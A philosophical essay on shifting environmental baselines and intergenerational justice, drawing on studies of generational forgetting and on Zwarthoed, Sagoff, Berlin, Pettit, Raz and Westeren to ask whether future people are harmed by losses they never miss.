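Communities can store memories in documents, inscriptions, monuments and folk stories, but people may not use them. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* reports that communities forget even extreme events such as floods and droughts, which nobody can ignore at the time. Stories also change as people retell them. Some scholars have wondered whether legends of giant beavers preserve a memory of a real species that died out about ten thousand years ago, but people may just as easily have invented them.

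Interviews can recover some of what families fail to pass on, but only while the oldest generation is alive. *Oral history as a citizen science tool to understand biodiversity loss* draws on interviews with three generations of residents of Morelia, Mexico, to reconstruct the recent history of the city's fireflies.

### Ten percent at a time

Small losses can add up to a large one if each generation measures only from its own starting point. Suppose each generation in Clark's town accepts the loss of 10 percent of the forest it grew up with. If the forest starts at 100 acres, then after *n* generations

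acres left = 100 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Generation | Acres it grows up with | Acres it leaves | Loss by its own baseline | Loss from the original forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 90 | 81 | 10% | 19% |
| Fifth | 66 | 59 | 10% | 41% |
| Tenth | 39 | 35 | 10% | 65% |

If each generation in a town clears a tenth of the forest it inherits, a 100-acre forest shrinks to about 59 acres after five generations and 35 after ten. No generation accepts a loss of more than a tenth, and a person who would have voted against clearing 65 acres never gets the chance, because nobody proposes that to the town.

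Knowing the forest's size one generation further back would make a large difference. Suppose that people in this town will accept a loss of up to 15 percent and will stop the clearing before it goes further. If each generation compares the forest only with the one it grew up with, it sees a loss of 10 percent and does nothing, and the clearing can go on forever. If each generation also knows how large the forest was when its parents were young, the second generation would see that continued clearing would bring the total loss to 19 percent, and it would stop at 85 of the original 100 acres.

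The arithmetic holds only if each generation accepts losing the same proportion of the forest. If each generation instead accepted the loss of ten acres, however many remained, the forest would be gone after ten generations. Real declines can also be much faster. The weight of Key West's trophy fish fell 88 percent in about 50 years, a loss of roughly two-thirds in each of two generations.

Soga and Gaston note that baselines can, in principle, also shift when an environment is improving. Children who grow up beside a river that their parents cleaned may take clean water for granted and feel no gain. If a change counted as a loss only when people noticed it, the same would have to be true of gains, and cleaning the river would have done nothing for these children. But it seems to have helped them, at least if they swim in the river.

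### People stop talking about the weather before they stop minding it

Surveys of what fishers remember cannot test the strict reading of premise 3, because they measure beliefs about the past, not distress or satisfaction. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured both whether people noticed unusual temperatures and what mood they were in, using the same population, in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*.

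Researchers used 2.18 billion messages posted on Twitter in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and each week of the year, they calculated how far the temperature differed from its average for that place and week between 1981 and 1990. They also counted how many messages were about the weather. As expected, people wrote more about weather that was unusual for the place and season.

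Interest in unusual weather wore off quickly. In the coldest part of the sample, a week three degrees Celsius below the old average no longer drew extra comment once a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues calculate that people judge whether weather is normal by comparing it with the weather two to eight years earlier. A baseline can therefore shift several times within one person's life, even without a new generation.

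People may have stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted, for instance by buying better coats or heaters, so that the cold troubled them less. Or they may only have come to expect it. To find out which, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of messages that did not mention the weather, using software that scores positive and negative words. Extreme temperatures made these messages more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the weather. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect.

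These Twitter users had stopped treating the weather as unusual, but it still lowered their mood. They are a real example of people being harmed without missing anything, like the imagined woman who is a little more tired than she would have been with woods to walk in and never connects the two. Anyone who asked these users what was wrong with the climate might have heard no complaints and concluded that nothing was wrong.

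The finding is limited because word-scoring software is a crude measure of mood, Twitter users are not a cross-section of the population, and failing to find adaptation over 15 years does not prove that it will never occur. Extreme temperatures are also physically unpleasant, whereas most of the losses the objector has in mind are not. A man who has never heard of the paddlefish has no reason to feel worse for its loss. For such losses, the research on shifting baselines supports the objector's claim that people will not miss what has gone, and offers no evidence that they are worse off.

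The same research also weakens the usual argument that later generations are *not* worse off, which is that they do not complain. People who have never heard of an option will not complain about its loss, however much it would have been worth to them. *Environmental Distress Among Dutch Young Adults* describes a substantial number of young people who were emotionally indifferent to their natural surroundings, and suggests shifting baselines as one explanation. If that is correct, their indifference reflects where they grew up, and is no better evidence about the value of nature than a devoted birdwatcher's enthusiasm.

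Moore and colleagues also projected their result forward under a high-emissions scenario. Warming over this century becomes very large relative to the 1981 to 2010 average. But if people judge each year by the weather of two to eight years before, the average year is only slightly warmer than they expect, and about a quarter of years are cooler. The public might therefore never experience the warming as a dramatic change.

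### Losses that nobody corrects

One argument against ignoring unmissed losses does not depend on any disputed theory of welfare. People judge how serious a decline is by comparing the present with what they consider normal. If what they consider normal falls as conditions worsen, the decline never looks serious and nobody stops it. Some of these declines end in harms that people do feel. A hedonist and a preference theorist can both accept this argument, because those harms consist of ordinary suffering and frustrated wants.

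Soga and Gaston describe feedback loops in which people who have grown used to a poorer environment tolerate further damage, expect less from conservation and set lower targets for it. The environment then gets worse, and the next generation grows used to that worse state.

Restoration targets are the easiest part to document. Human activity has affected the Dogger Bank, a large sandbank in the North Sea, since before the sixteenth century, and its fish have long been in decline. In 2012, a British government adviser based its restoration objectives for the protected area there on data from the previous ten years. Earlier data often do not exist. Most European wildlife monitoring schemes began in the late twentieth century, when human pressure was already more than half its present level. The earliest figures available to an official may therefore describe an environment that was already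 badly damaged.

A wrong baseline can also prevent people from finding the cause of a problem. In New Zealand, young snapper are absent from estuaries that used to serve as nurseries. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* explains that people regard these estuaries as healthy, so the absence of the fish seems paradoxical, and they have misjudged how sustainable the snapper stock is. If catches fell, fishers would notice, but they might not think of repairing an estuary that had looked the same all their lives.

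There is less evidence that forgetting makes people less willing to act. For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues surveyed the British public about ten bird species and found signs of a shifting baseline. They describe their study as the first empirical investigation of how the syndrome affects people's views on the need for conservation, although scientists had been discussing it for 25 years. McClenachan and others reported in 2018 that shifted baselines reduce what people will pay for conservation.

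A study in Arizona shows how hard it is to isolate such effects. Decades of fire prevention had made the pine forests there unusually dense, and people who lived near them were less likely than others to agree to thinning or controlled burning. The researchers inferred that these residents had come to see a dense forest as healthy. But they might have objected because they would have to live with the smoke from burning and the noise from thinning. Whatever their motive, they would notice if the forest burned fiercely, as dense forests are liable to do eventually.

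A defender of the objection could offer one reply that people will act once a loss begins to hurt, so it matters little whether they noticed it earlier. This is sometimes true, but the fishers of the Yangtze knew that their river was in trouble, and by then the baiji was probably gone. Acting late can't undo an irreversible loss, and it is difficult if nobody remembers what the working system was like. The same could be true of a skill that everyone has handed over to machines.

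The second reply is that the argument does not apply to a loss that never leads to any felt harm. In Zwarthoed's version of the world of plastic trees, technology has replaced everything that living things did for human survival, so no collapse will follow. This reply is correct, so the argument from uncorrected loss cannot refute the objection in its strict form. But the argument does make the objection much harder to use in practice. A town or government deciding whether to let something go seldom knows whether the loss will stay harmless, and it cannot rely on later generations to become discontented if it was wrong.

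It is also unclear what later people should compare their world with. Soga and Gaston say that no single baseline is correct. *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities* points out that coral reefs have changed throughout their history, with or without human interference, so anyone who picks a date is also deciding what a reef should be like. Even by the 1950s, fishing had already changed the waters around Key West. Commercial fleets had been catching large groupers there since at least the 1880s and had reduced the number of sharks in the 1930s and 1940s.

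The argument from uncorrected loss doesn't require a correct baseline, only that later people have enough information about earlier states to recognise a long decline and decide for themselves whether to reverse it. Keeping records is cheap compared with keeping forests, but it may achieve less. In their 2024 review, Soga and Gaston note that informing people about the environment often has only a limited and short-lived effect, and they regard restoring natural places, even on a small scale, as the most direct remedy. On that view, showing the old resident's granddaughter a map of the vanished woods would do less than planting an acre for her to walk in. If the acre worked, she might start to want the other 99, and the town would have created a wish it could not satisfy in her lifetime.

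## May one generation raise the next to want less?

The town could make sure that the granddaughter never wants woods, instead of planting an acre of trees and risking her disappointment. Her elders could clear the last trees, spend the proceeds and teach the children to love the river. If contentment is all that matters, the children would have no complaint. Most people will object, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with this, because adults always shape what children want.

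### Deliberate, foreseen and unavoidable shaping

The town council shapes tastes deliberately if it orders school lessons designed to make woods seem dull. It shapes them foreseeably if it clears the woods for a factory and expects, but does not intend, that children will get used to the result. Some influence is unavoidable because children learn to like the food, games and places they grow up with. Makoff and Read say that "care" describes our relation to later people better than "justice" does, since earlier people create the conditions in which later ones live.

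We cannot tell these cases apart by how satisfied people are, because people can be equally satisfied in all of them. Page (2008), in *Intergenerational Justice of What*, imagines descendants who adapt to a changed climate, though nobody intended them to, and become its contented victims. If justice requires only that generations have equal welfare, these people have suffered no injustice. Page considers this a reason not to use welfare as the measure.

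The cases do differ in what we can blame people for. Nobody does wrong just by influencing children, since that is unavoidable. But a council that foresees how a factory will change the next generation's tastes could choose another plan, so it cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't intend the change. Deliberate shaping also raises a question about motive, since the council might order the lessons for the children's sake or to make its own consumption look harmless.

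Zwarthoed (2015) argues in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice* that once people understand how upbringing forms tastes, they have to decide how to bring up children, and no decision is perfectly neutral. In rich societies, she says, the alternative to teaching children frugal tastes is usually to let advertising and habit form expensive ones.

### Two generations with equal prospects

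Zwarthoed imagines two successive generations, G1 and G2, and supposes that each must leave the next with prospects for well-being at least as good as those it received. Well-being here means the satisfaction of the preferences people would have after careful thought, with as much information as is worth the trouble of getting. She doubts that this is the best theory of justice, but she wants to know whether someone who holds it can answer its critics.

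To measure prospects, she takes every complete life plan open to a typical member of a generation, estimates how satisfied that person would be with each, and adds up the scores. In her example the total is 40 for both generations, although their plans differ. In a version with invented occupations and scores, a member of G1 might choose between forestry (12), farming (20) and carpentry (8). By G2's time forestry has gone, and the choices are farming (15), carpentry (10) and designing computer games (15). By this measure G1 has treated G2 fairly, because a new option made up for the one that closed.

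Adding up the scores is an odd way to measure prospects, since nobody leads more than one of these lives. Forty nearly identical jobs worth 1 point each would also total 40, though most people would much rather have G1's choices. Zwarthoed deals with part of this problem by requiring varied options.

The measure does show how one generation could meet its obligation to the next by raising it to want less. Suppose nobody had invented computer games, so that G2's total was only 25. G1 could make up the missing 15 points by leaving more resources or better technology. It could also bring up its children to get more satisfaction from farming and carpentry. Zwarthoed, following Tor Otterholt, calls this second option the Taste Approach.

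### The case for frugal tastes

A preference is cheap, in Zwarthoed's sense, if it takes few scarce resources to satisfy. Having cheap preferences is different from being poor. A man who can afford only beans still has expensive preferences if he longs for steak, and a rich woman who prefers beans has cheap ones.

Whether a preference is cheap depends on what we compare it with. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *"Equality of what?" and intergenerational justice* (2012), compares the tastes of different generations, supposing each had only the goods available to the other. Zwarthoed compares the tastes people have with those they could have acquired from a different upbringing. She imagines a short generation that could learn to be satisfied with anything from one to seven pieces of bread a day, and a tall one that needs between five and ten. Short people who want five pieces have cheap tastes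 compared with the tall generation. By Zwarthoed's standard their tastes are not cheap, because they could have learned to be satisfied with one. Her comparison is the relevant one for deciding what to teach children, because education can change their tastes but not their height.

The best argument for teaching children preferences that take few resources to satisfy is that such preferences benefit the children themselves. Suppose two children each inherit 20 units of resources, and one needs 10 to be fully satisfied while the other needs 30. The first has 10 units left over for emergencies or to give away, and the second is 10 units short. The frugal child is better off even if her parents used up nothing, so the argument does not depend on anyone's wish to consume more. The argument is stronger if resources will be scarce. Zwarthoed cites a 2014 estimate by the conservation organisation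 WWF that humanity was using one and a half times what the Earth could regenerate.

A frugal generation might produce less, because people who want expensive things have more reason to work and invent. Zwarthoed answers that it would be rash to count on resources growing indefinitely. She also notes that teaching frugal tastes does not itself close any option, although it makes expensive ways of life harder to adopt because fewer people will live that way. The granddaughter could learn to enjoy the riverside park while the woods were still standing, so a good reason to teach her to enjoy it is not by itself a reason to fell the trees.

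### Could people learn to want worthless things?

One objection is that people might learn to be satisfied with things that are not worth wanting. Zwarthoed replies that cheap things, such as watching sunsets, can be worth wanting. She adds that careful thought would rule out many bad preferences. For example, someone who understood what a starvation diet would do to her health would not normally want one.

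Bykvist goes further in a 2009 chapter, which Gosseries and Meyer summarise in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*. He begins with a problem for the view that we should choose the outcome its inhabitants would prefer more strongly. Suppose that in one outcome people would hate their lives but strongly prefer them to the alternative, which they would hate even more. In the other, the same people would love their lives but prefer them only slightly to the first. On this view, we should bring about the lives people would hate.

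Bykvist therefore compares how much a person would favour each life while living it, instead of how strongly she would prefer it to the other. This blocks one way of abusing the Taste Approach. G1 could make its children strongly prefer a bare life by teaching them to dread every other kind, but they could have that preference without much favouring the life they have.

Even with this change, G1 can teach its children to love whatever is left. Bykvist therefore adds that what people favour must merit concern. Whether something merits concern does not depend on how people feel about it, so he gives up premise 2 of the objection, that a life goes worse only if it feels worse or leaves some preference unsatisfied. Zwarthoed accepts that a purely subjective theory cannot fully meet this objection and remain purely subjective.

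The condition would not help the granddaughter, since a walk by a river merits as much concern as a walk in a wood. It might give us grounds to condemn a world of plastic trees, but only if someone explained why affection for a plastic tree is misplaced.

### Autonomy as a result of education

A second objection is that such teaching would violate children's autonomy. Adults can choose to take up frugal tastes and remain autonomous, as the Stoics did through character planning, but children acquire tastes before they can judge them.

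Zwarthoed replies with the philosopher Matthew Clayton's distinction between autonomy as a precondition of education and autonomy as its end-state. On the first view, educators must not instil any values or preferences that children have not yet had the chance to assess. On the second, they may, provided they also teach children the skills to question and reject those values and preferences later. Clayton favours the stricter view for religion. Zwarthoed argues that nobody could follow it for consumption, because parents have to feed, clothe and house their children in some particular way, so the most they can achieve is autonomy as an end-state.

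This answers the charge that easily satisfied preferences and autonomy are incompatible, but it does not explain why someone who cares only about satisfaction should bother with autonomy. Conditioning would produce satisfaction more reliably. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people get what they want and never want what they can't get. If G1 could condition G2 that thoroughly, G2 would never feel deprived.

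Zwarthoed offers two reasons why autonomy improves people's prospects. One comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that autonomy suits societies in which technology, work and moral opinion keep changing, because people there need to adapt. The other is that an upbringing may not fit the child, and someone who can revise her preferences can adopt ones she can endorse.

Someone determined to condition people could make them endorse a preference as well as hold it. Zwarthoed answers that those who do the conditioning can't foresee everything that might go wrong. She imagines people raised as vegans whose bodies stop using plant protein efficiently. If their teachers had conditioned them to feel impure after eating meat, they would stay on a diet that no longer did them good. Children also pick up religious and sexual attitudes from parents, schools and churches, and some of these will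 make them unhappy. They need to be able to question such attitudes, and that ability also lets them question their taste for cheap things.

These are good reasons against any conditioning that people could carry out now, but only because that conditioning would be clumsy. If G1 could instil only indifference to woods, leave every other attitude open to question and be sure that no one would ever be happier with woods, neither reason would apply. A theory that counts only satisfaction would then give no grounds for objecting to the method.

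### What G1 must still leave behind

Lippert-Rasmussen objects on grounds of fairness. If the children can live well on little, their parents seem free to spend the rest. Zwarthoed compares such parents to the Thénardiers, the innkeepers in *Les Misérables* who indulge themselves while raising their foster child, Cosette, in hardship.

Zwarthoed's answer is partly practical. Children learn frugality largely by example, so parents who want to teach it must live frugally too, and then they will not need the extra resources. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs reports wearing a watch that his children would never wear. But this restrains only people who raise or teach children, and Zwarthoed admits that everyone else could keep spending.

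Her main answer follows from her account of autonomy. If G1 should raise G2 to be able to change its mind, some members of G2 may come to want more expensive lives. The ability to revise a preference is of little use without the means to act on the new one, so G1 must leave more than a contented G2 would need.

Suppose G2 will have 100 members, that a frugal life takes 10 units of resources and that an expensive one takes 30.

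| G2's preferences | Resources needed |
|---|---|
| All 100 stay frugal | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |
| 20 come to want an expensive life | (80 × 10) + (20 × 30) = 1,400 |
| All 100 want an expensive life | 100 × 30 = 3,000 |

If G1 expects a fifth of its successors to change their minds, it has to leave 1,400 units rather than 1,000. This is still far less than it would have to leave if it had taught expensive tastes. Zwarthoed accepts this result. She does not think G1 has to provide for every taste that G2 might develop, because people can revise their preferences without a millionaire's fortune.

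The argument therefore defeats the claim that G1 may consume at will, but only if people in G2 might change their minds. If none of them ever will, the extra 400 units satisfy no one, and someone who measures everything by satisfaction would say that G1 was free to spend them.

G1 can also affect how many people change their minds. Few people come to want a thing they have never heard of, so if the council removed the books and films about forests along with the trees, the 20 might become 2, even if the schools taught critical thinking very well. Zwarthoed could object that the remaining preferences would not be properly informed. But her standard allows for how hard information is to get, and it is hard to find out what life was like with something that no longer exists.

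The argument gives more protection to things that cannot be divided. G1 can save 40 percent of its money but not 40 percent of a bird species' existence. If even a few people might come to care about the bird, G1 has to keep the species alive or leave those people unable to act on their new preference. But the reason for keeping it is still the chance that someone will want it. We can say that G2 needs the option even if no one will ever want it only if we value the ability to choose for more than the satisfaction it brings, as Zwarthoed does in her later article on plastic trees.

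Measuring justice by resources instead of satisfaction does not entirely remove the temptation to adapt people to a damaged world. Page points out that if health and talents count as resources, a generation could ruin the climate and compensate its descendants by altering their genes so that they flourish in the heat.

### Sagoff's answer and the charge of paternalism

Mark Sagoff (1974), in *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, would not start from what future people will want. He agrees with Krieger that people can learn to enjoy artificial surroundings. He describes a man in Oklahoma City who tired of watering his lawn and replaced it with artificial turf and fake shrubs for $7,000. The neighbours thought he was crazy until a drought killed their lawns. Sagoff sees nothing wrong with the artificial lawn if comfort and cost are what matter.

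Sagoff concludes that future people's enjoyment is not what matters. People enjoy flattery and used to enjoy public hangings, and he denies that the enjoyment counts in favour of either. In his view, "it is what we do that justifies the pleasure we take in it". On that view, showing that future people would enjoy a plastic forest would not help justify giving them one.

In a student seminar paper in *T3 Seminar Papers for Week 2*, Robertson describes Sagoff's positive view as a responsibility *for* the future more than *to* it, owed to an ideal and not to a coming generation. On this view, some environments are better than others, and people now should preserve the better ones and bring their successors to value them. The successors' indifference would not excuse destroying a forest, because the duty was never to give them what they want.

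Sagoff's examples do not show that a taste for artificial nature is bad. Enjoying hangings is bad because people are killed at them, but the man with the plastic lawn hurts nobody and saves water. Sagoff needs a separate argument that real nature is better.

The obvious complaint is that this is paternalism, since one generation decides what is good for another and then trains it to agree. According to Resources' *Environmental Economics an Epitaph*, Sagoff himself accuses environmental economists of paternalism for replacing people's actual choices with hypothetical ones.

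The complaint applies at least as much to teaching people to want less. A council shapes what children will like whether it teaches them to love woods or to do without them, and it cannot avoid doing one or the other because, as Zwarthoed points out, no upbringing is neutral. But children who inherit a wood and a taste for it can still cut it down if they decide that their elders overvalued it, but they could not easily turn a car park back into a wood.

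Sagoff's policy also has a risk. If the council teaches children to love the woods and a fire or a later council destroys them, those children will grieve for something that children with frugal tastes would not have missed. A parent could reasonably try to raise a child who loves the woods but could be happy without them. The child would then cope better if the woods were lost, and her tastes would not give anyone an excuse to fell the trees.

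## Which options do future people need, if not those they would miss?

If people come to like whatever they inherit, an earlier generation cannot use their tastes to decide what to leave them. Barry suggested leaving their options open, but every generation closes some options and opens others. Zwarthoed imagines a future in which nobody can see a golden-cheeked warbler, a songbird that nests in Texas, but everyone can have a vaccine against the common cold. We need a way to measure an option set before we can say whether these people have more or fewer options than their ancestors.

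Counting options is the simplest way to compare what people can choose from, but it gives being able to brush one's teeth either before or after a shower as much weight as a choice between two careers. Amartya Sen objected that counting also ignores how good the options are. If one person can choose among three things she regards as bad, terrible and disastrously terrible, and another among three she regards as good, excellent and incomparably excellent, they have equal opportunity by this measure. Counting ignores variety too, so a town could replace its woods with a second and a third bowling alley and appear to have given its children more options. Gerald Dworkin pointed out that an extra option can even leave a person worse off. For instance, robbers have a reason to threaten a night clerk who can open the safe, but not one who can't.

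If we instead value an option set by the option its owner likes best, our measure amounts to preference satisfaction and gives us no reason to leave anyone a choice. If the granddaughter rates a walk by the river at 9 out of 10, and her grandmother once gave the woods the same score, their sets are equally good. The granddaughter's set would still score 9 if the town closed the cinema, the library and the rowing club, as long as she liked the river best.

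Zwarthoed pointed out that later people's tastes depend on what they inherit, so uncertainty about those tastes is not a reason to preserve options they would not miss. If people who grow up with only a river will love rivers, leaving them only the river is certain to please them.

Hormio (2017), in *Climate change mitigation, sustainability and non-substitutability*, argues for keeping options open without relying on data about preferences. Hormio worries more that people now will leave their successors no real decisions to make than that they will choose wrongly for them. Using up a natural resource often does this, because it turns something with many possible uses into something with few. For example, a town that cuts its trees into planks can't turn them back into trees. That is a reason to keep the trees whatever future people will want, but only if it matters that people make decisions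 and don't merely get results they like.

### Could a prisoner free himself by losing the wish to leave?

One reason an option might matter to people who would never miss it is freedom. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free if nothing hinders him from doing what he wants to do. Bishop Bramhall asked him about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis and does not know that someone has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the shut door does not impede the man until he wants to play.

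The philosopher Isaiah Berlin saw that defining freedom as doing what one wants has an absurd consequence. A prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave his cell. "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free," Berlin wrote. He therefore corrected the definition so that a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to her, how open they are and where they lead, including the doors she never tries.

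Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, sets out the difference in terms of probabilities, in a lecture whose argument he published at length in 2011. For a Hobbesian, what counts is the chance that someone will obstruct the choice a person actually makes. For the prisoner, that is

P(he stays) × P(guards stop him if he stays) + P(he tries to leave) × P(guards stop him if he tries to leave).

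Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a prisoner will try to leave, and the guards are certain to stop him if he does. If we measure his unfreedom by the overall chance that he will be stopped, it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Once he has lost all wish to leave, it is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and by this measure he is perfectly free. Berlin instead considers each option separately. The chance that the guards would stop the prisoner if he tried to leave is 1 both before and after he changes his mind.

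The same reasoning applies to people born after a loss. The granddaughter's indifference to woods does not restore the option that the council took away. Pettit adds that people can take away an option by hiding it as well as by blocking it, and a council that removed every book about forests would be hiding one.

Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. Suppose every door is open to a person, but only because a doorkeeper who could lock them at will happens to be friendly. If she counted as free, she could free herself by flattering the doorkeeper, which seems as absurd as freeing herself by giving up her wishes. Pettit concludes that a free person must not depend on anyone's goodwill in this way. This standard is demanding between generations, because later people always depend on what earlier people chose to leave, and cannot even flatter them. Laws that restrain the living might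 reduce this dependence, but nothing could end it.

However, a person who is less free is not necessarily worse off. If the man in Bramhall's example happily spends the afternoon reading, the shut door makes him less free because he can't play tennis, but it would be strange to say that his life has gone worse. So a defender of the objection can accept everything Berlin says about freedom and deny that it has any bearing on welfare. Berlin also argued that people ought to have an area of life in which they are their own masters. That is a reason to object to closing off options even when nobody's welfare is at stake, and so to reject premise 1, which ties harm to welfare. But nobody can keep every option open, and the argument does not settle which options a person needs to be her own master.

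### The Man in the Pit and the Hounded Woman

Joseph Raz offered an answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Zwarthoed builds on it. In Raz's account, an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. She needs adequate options, independence from coercion and manipulation, and the mental abilities to form fairly complex intentions and plan how to carry them out.

Raz uses two imaginary cases to explain what makes options adequate. A man falls into a pit and cannot get out. He has enough food, water and shelter to live out his life there, but his only choices are trivial, such as whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his left ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that wants to eat her. Her decisions are momentous because any of them could get her killed, but escaping the animal takes up all her strength and thought. Neither is autonomous, because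 he can control nothing important and she can attend to only one thing.

Adequate options therefore include some with lasting consequences as well as trivial ones. More than one must let a person keep the life she has, including the projects and relationships that make it worth living. Options must also be varied, which for Raz means that throughout her life she can pursue activities that together use all the capacities humans have an innate drive to use. These are the capacities to move about, exercise the body, stimulate the senses, engage the imagination and the affections, and occupy the mind. She must also be free to leave any of them undeveloped.

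Raz's test avoids the problems with the other measures. Two more bowling alleys add almost nothing to variety, and a person's options can fail the test even if she likes one of them very much. Raz also meant the test to apply across cultures, so we can use it to compare generations whose tastes have nothing in common.

Raz's man remembers life outside the pit and presumably misses it. Suppose instead that he was born there, has never heard of anywhere else and is content, so that he misses nothing. If premise 2 is right and a life goes worse only when it feels worse or leaves a preference unsatisfied, nothing is wrong with his life. Yet he has never made an important decision, so he has hardly shaped his own life. Someone who thinks this is bad for him must reject premise 2. Someone who thinks his life goes well enough can instead reject premise 1, on the grounds that whoever left him there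 failed to give him something he was due. A person who values only satisfaction will reject neither premise, and Raz's account gives her no reason to change her mind, because it assumes that autonomy is valuable.

### Do people need anything alive?

Zwarthoed applies Raz's account to the world of plastic trees, in which technology secures survival and everyone is content. People there still make both trivial and important decisions, and no animal hunts them. They could not live as birdwatchers or animists, but she thinks it would be unreasonable to require each generation to keep every past way of life possible. So the question is whether their options are varied enough.

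A wholly artificial world seems at first to offer people enough options. Living things give people occasion to climb, listen, worship and wonder how birds find their way south, but without them people could still travel by car and plane, train on gym equipment, play exciting computer games, puzzle over contemporary art and do mathematics. Zwarthoed admits that it would be disappointing for her argument if these options were enough.

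Zwarthoed responds by distinguishing two readings of the test. The first requires that people's options allow them to develop each human capacity to a sufficient degree, while the second requires that they be able to develop each capacity fully. The artificial world probably passes on the first reading but may fail on the second. Raz does not choose between them, but he does say that an autonomous person must be able to choose a life of self-realisation, in which she develops all her capacities fully, although she need not choose it. Zwarthoed infers that the second reading is correct.

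The inference follows if "full" means the same thing in both places, but the second reading is then very demanding. Before the violin and the telescope were invented, people could not develop their hearing or their curiosity as far as some can now. If full development means the most that any set of options could allow, no generation has ever had adequate options or could leave them to the next. If it means something less, we need to know how much less, and the distinction between full and sufficient becomes less clear. Zwarthoed notes that the second reading might require expensive saving by the present generation, and leaves that issue to a complete theory of justice.

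She cites psychological research on several benefits of spending time in nature to show that living things are necessary for full development. One of these benefits, enjoyment, doesn't help her argument, because people who had never known nature might not have a taste for it.

Another benefit is restoration, the recovery of energy and concentration that everyday demands use up. In an experiment published in 1991, students on average proofread better after spending time in a nature reserve than after spending time in a city or relaxing in artificial surroundings. Better concentration would presumably help people develop their other capacities. But engineers might be able to reproduce whatever causes this effect, and the effect may occur only in people who already like nature. Zwarthoed therefore considers this support uncertain.

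Zwarthoed puts more weight on learning and personal development. In nature, people can usually tell what is under their control. A walker knows that she can get from one valley to the next and that she can't stop the rain, whereas someone who fails to get a job may never know how much of it was her own doing. Nature also doesn't judge anyone, which may help people build self-esteem. Children can practise naming, sorting and explaining the many forms of plants and animals, and may feel wonder and fear as they do. Zwarthoed says the evidence for these effects on children is limited and partly theoretical.

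Most of this would survive in the world she describes, which still has its sky, soil and seas. People could still cross a mountain range of bare rock or sail in a storm, and learn what they could and couldn't control in surroundings that don't judge them. Only the benefits that come from the variety and complexity of living things would disappear.

Zwarthoed acknowledges a further limitation of the studies. They compare people who have a little contact with nature to those who have a lot, in a world where nature is always within reach. They may help a city decide whether to build another park, but nobody has studied people for whom nature does not exist. She therefore conjectures that encountering living things, which are complex and which nobody designed, may develop the mind and the feelings in ways that human products can't. Without living things, everything complex that people encountered,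 apart from rocks and weather, would be made by people. The conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't show that people in such a world would be unable to run their own lives.

Zwarthoed's argument, if it is right, has limits that make it easier to accept. She sees no duty to preserve the AIDS virus or plagues of locusts. She also does not require wilderness, since even a pot plant grows partly independently of its owner's plans, although she doubts that pot plants alone would be enough for people.

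Zwarthoed also considers whether a generation could fell its trees and leave seeds in a seed bank, so that later people could still have trees if they wanted them. She replies that choosing to spend time among existing trees differs from choosing to plant seeds in order to experience something one has never encountered. People who have never seen a tree may not think planting one is worth the trouble. An option can therefore remain available even though hardly anybody could find a reason to take it up. For example, the granddaughter's town could replant its woods, but nobody of her age is likely to propose it.

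### Options held in trust

Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, also starts from Raz's idea of autonomy but puts it in terms of rights. Westeren argues that future people have a right to pursue their own conception of a good life, which requires means and options, and a right to form that conception without unjustified interference from people alive now. A tyrant who lets people value what they like but bans everything they value violates the first right, while a generation violates the second if it leaves its successors artificial rivers and relies on their never wanting a real one.

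The second right matters more for unmissed losses, because the first gives nothing to someone who doesn't want to pursue the missing option. Nobody can avoid influencing what later people value, but Westeren argues that the degree of influence varies. A generation that leaves only one meaningful option has in effect decided what its successors will like, while one that leaves a wide range lets their preferences go in many directions. This responds to Zwarthoed's point about uncertainty, since the reason not to leave only a river is that doing so may be certain to produce people who love rivers.

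From the two rights, Westeren derives five dimensions for judging what one generation does to the autonomy of the next:

- Basic needs: later people should have what they need to survive and function.
- Sufficient options: each of them should be able to make meaningful choices, both large and small.
- Diversity: people with different ideas of a good life should be able to live by them.
- Indeterminacy: nobody should try to fix in advance what they will value.
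- Minimal direction: decisions about what to keep should steer them as little as possible towards what people value now.

The last two are there partly to answer an objection from the philosopher John O'Neill, who holds that any bequest beyond basic needs involves a judgement about what is good. O'Neill says that people preserve an ancient wood because they think it is valuable, not so that their descendants can choose between keeping it and pulping it. Westeren accepts that many people preserve things for this reason, but replies that another reason to do so is that a varied set of options helps people to lead autonomous lives, whether or not those who preserved the options liked them.

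That reply takes Westeren far from Sagoff, who wants people to pass on both good environments and the taste for them. It is also hard to follow in practice, because people who choose what to preserve without much regard for what they value have to spend effort on things they don't care about. Few people will do that for long, and some of the best-kept woods survive because somebody loved them.

Westeren says that the living hold future people's rights in trust, since future people can't yet exercise them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg applied this idea to children. A small child can't choose a career, but her parents can wrong her now by making it impossible for her to choose one later. The rights belong to whoever comes to occupy a certain position in the future, so we don't need to know who that will be. If that person would not otherwise have existed, she can't complain that earlier people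 made her worse off, but she can complain that they knew someone like her would come along and did not act accordingly.

Rights-based replies to the non-identity problem face the difficulty that a contented person might waive a right to something she does not want. The idea of a trust also helps here. A trustee may not spend a child's inheritance on the grounds that the child will grow up not to want it, least of all if the trustee is raising her to feel that way. Only the child may give the money away, and only once she is of age.

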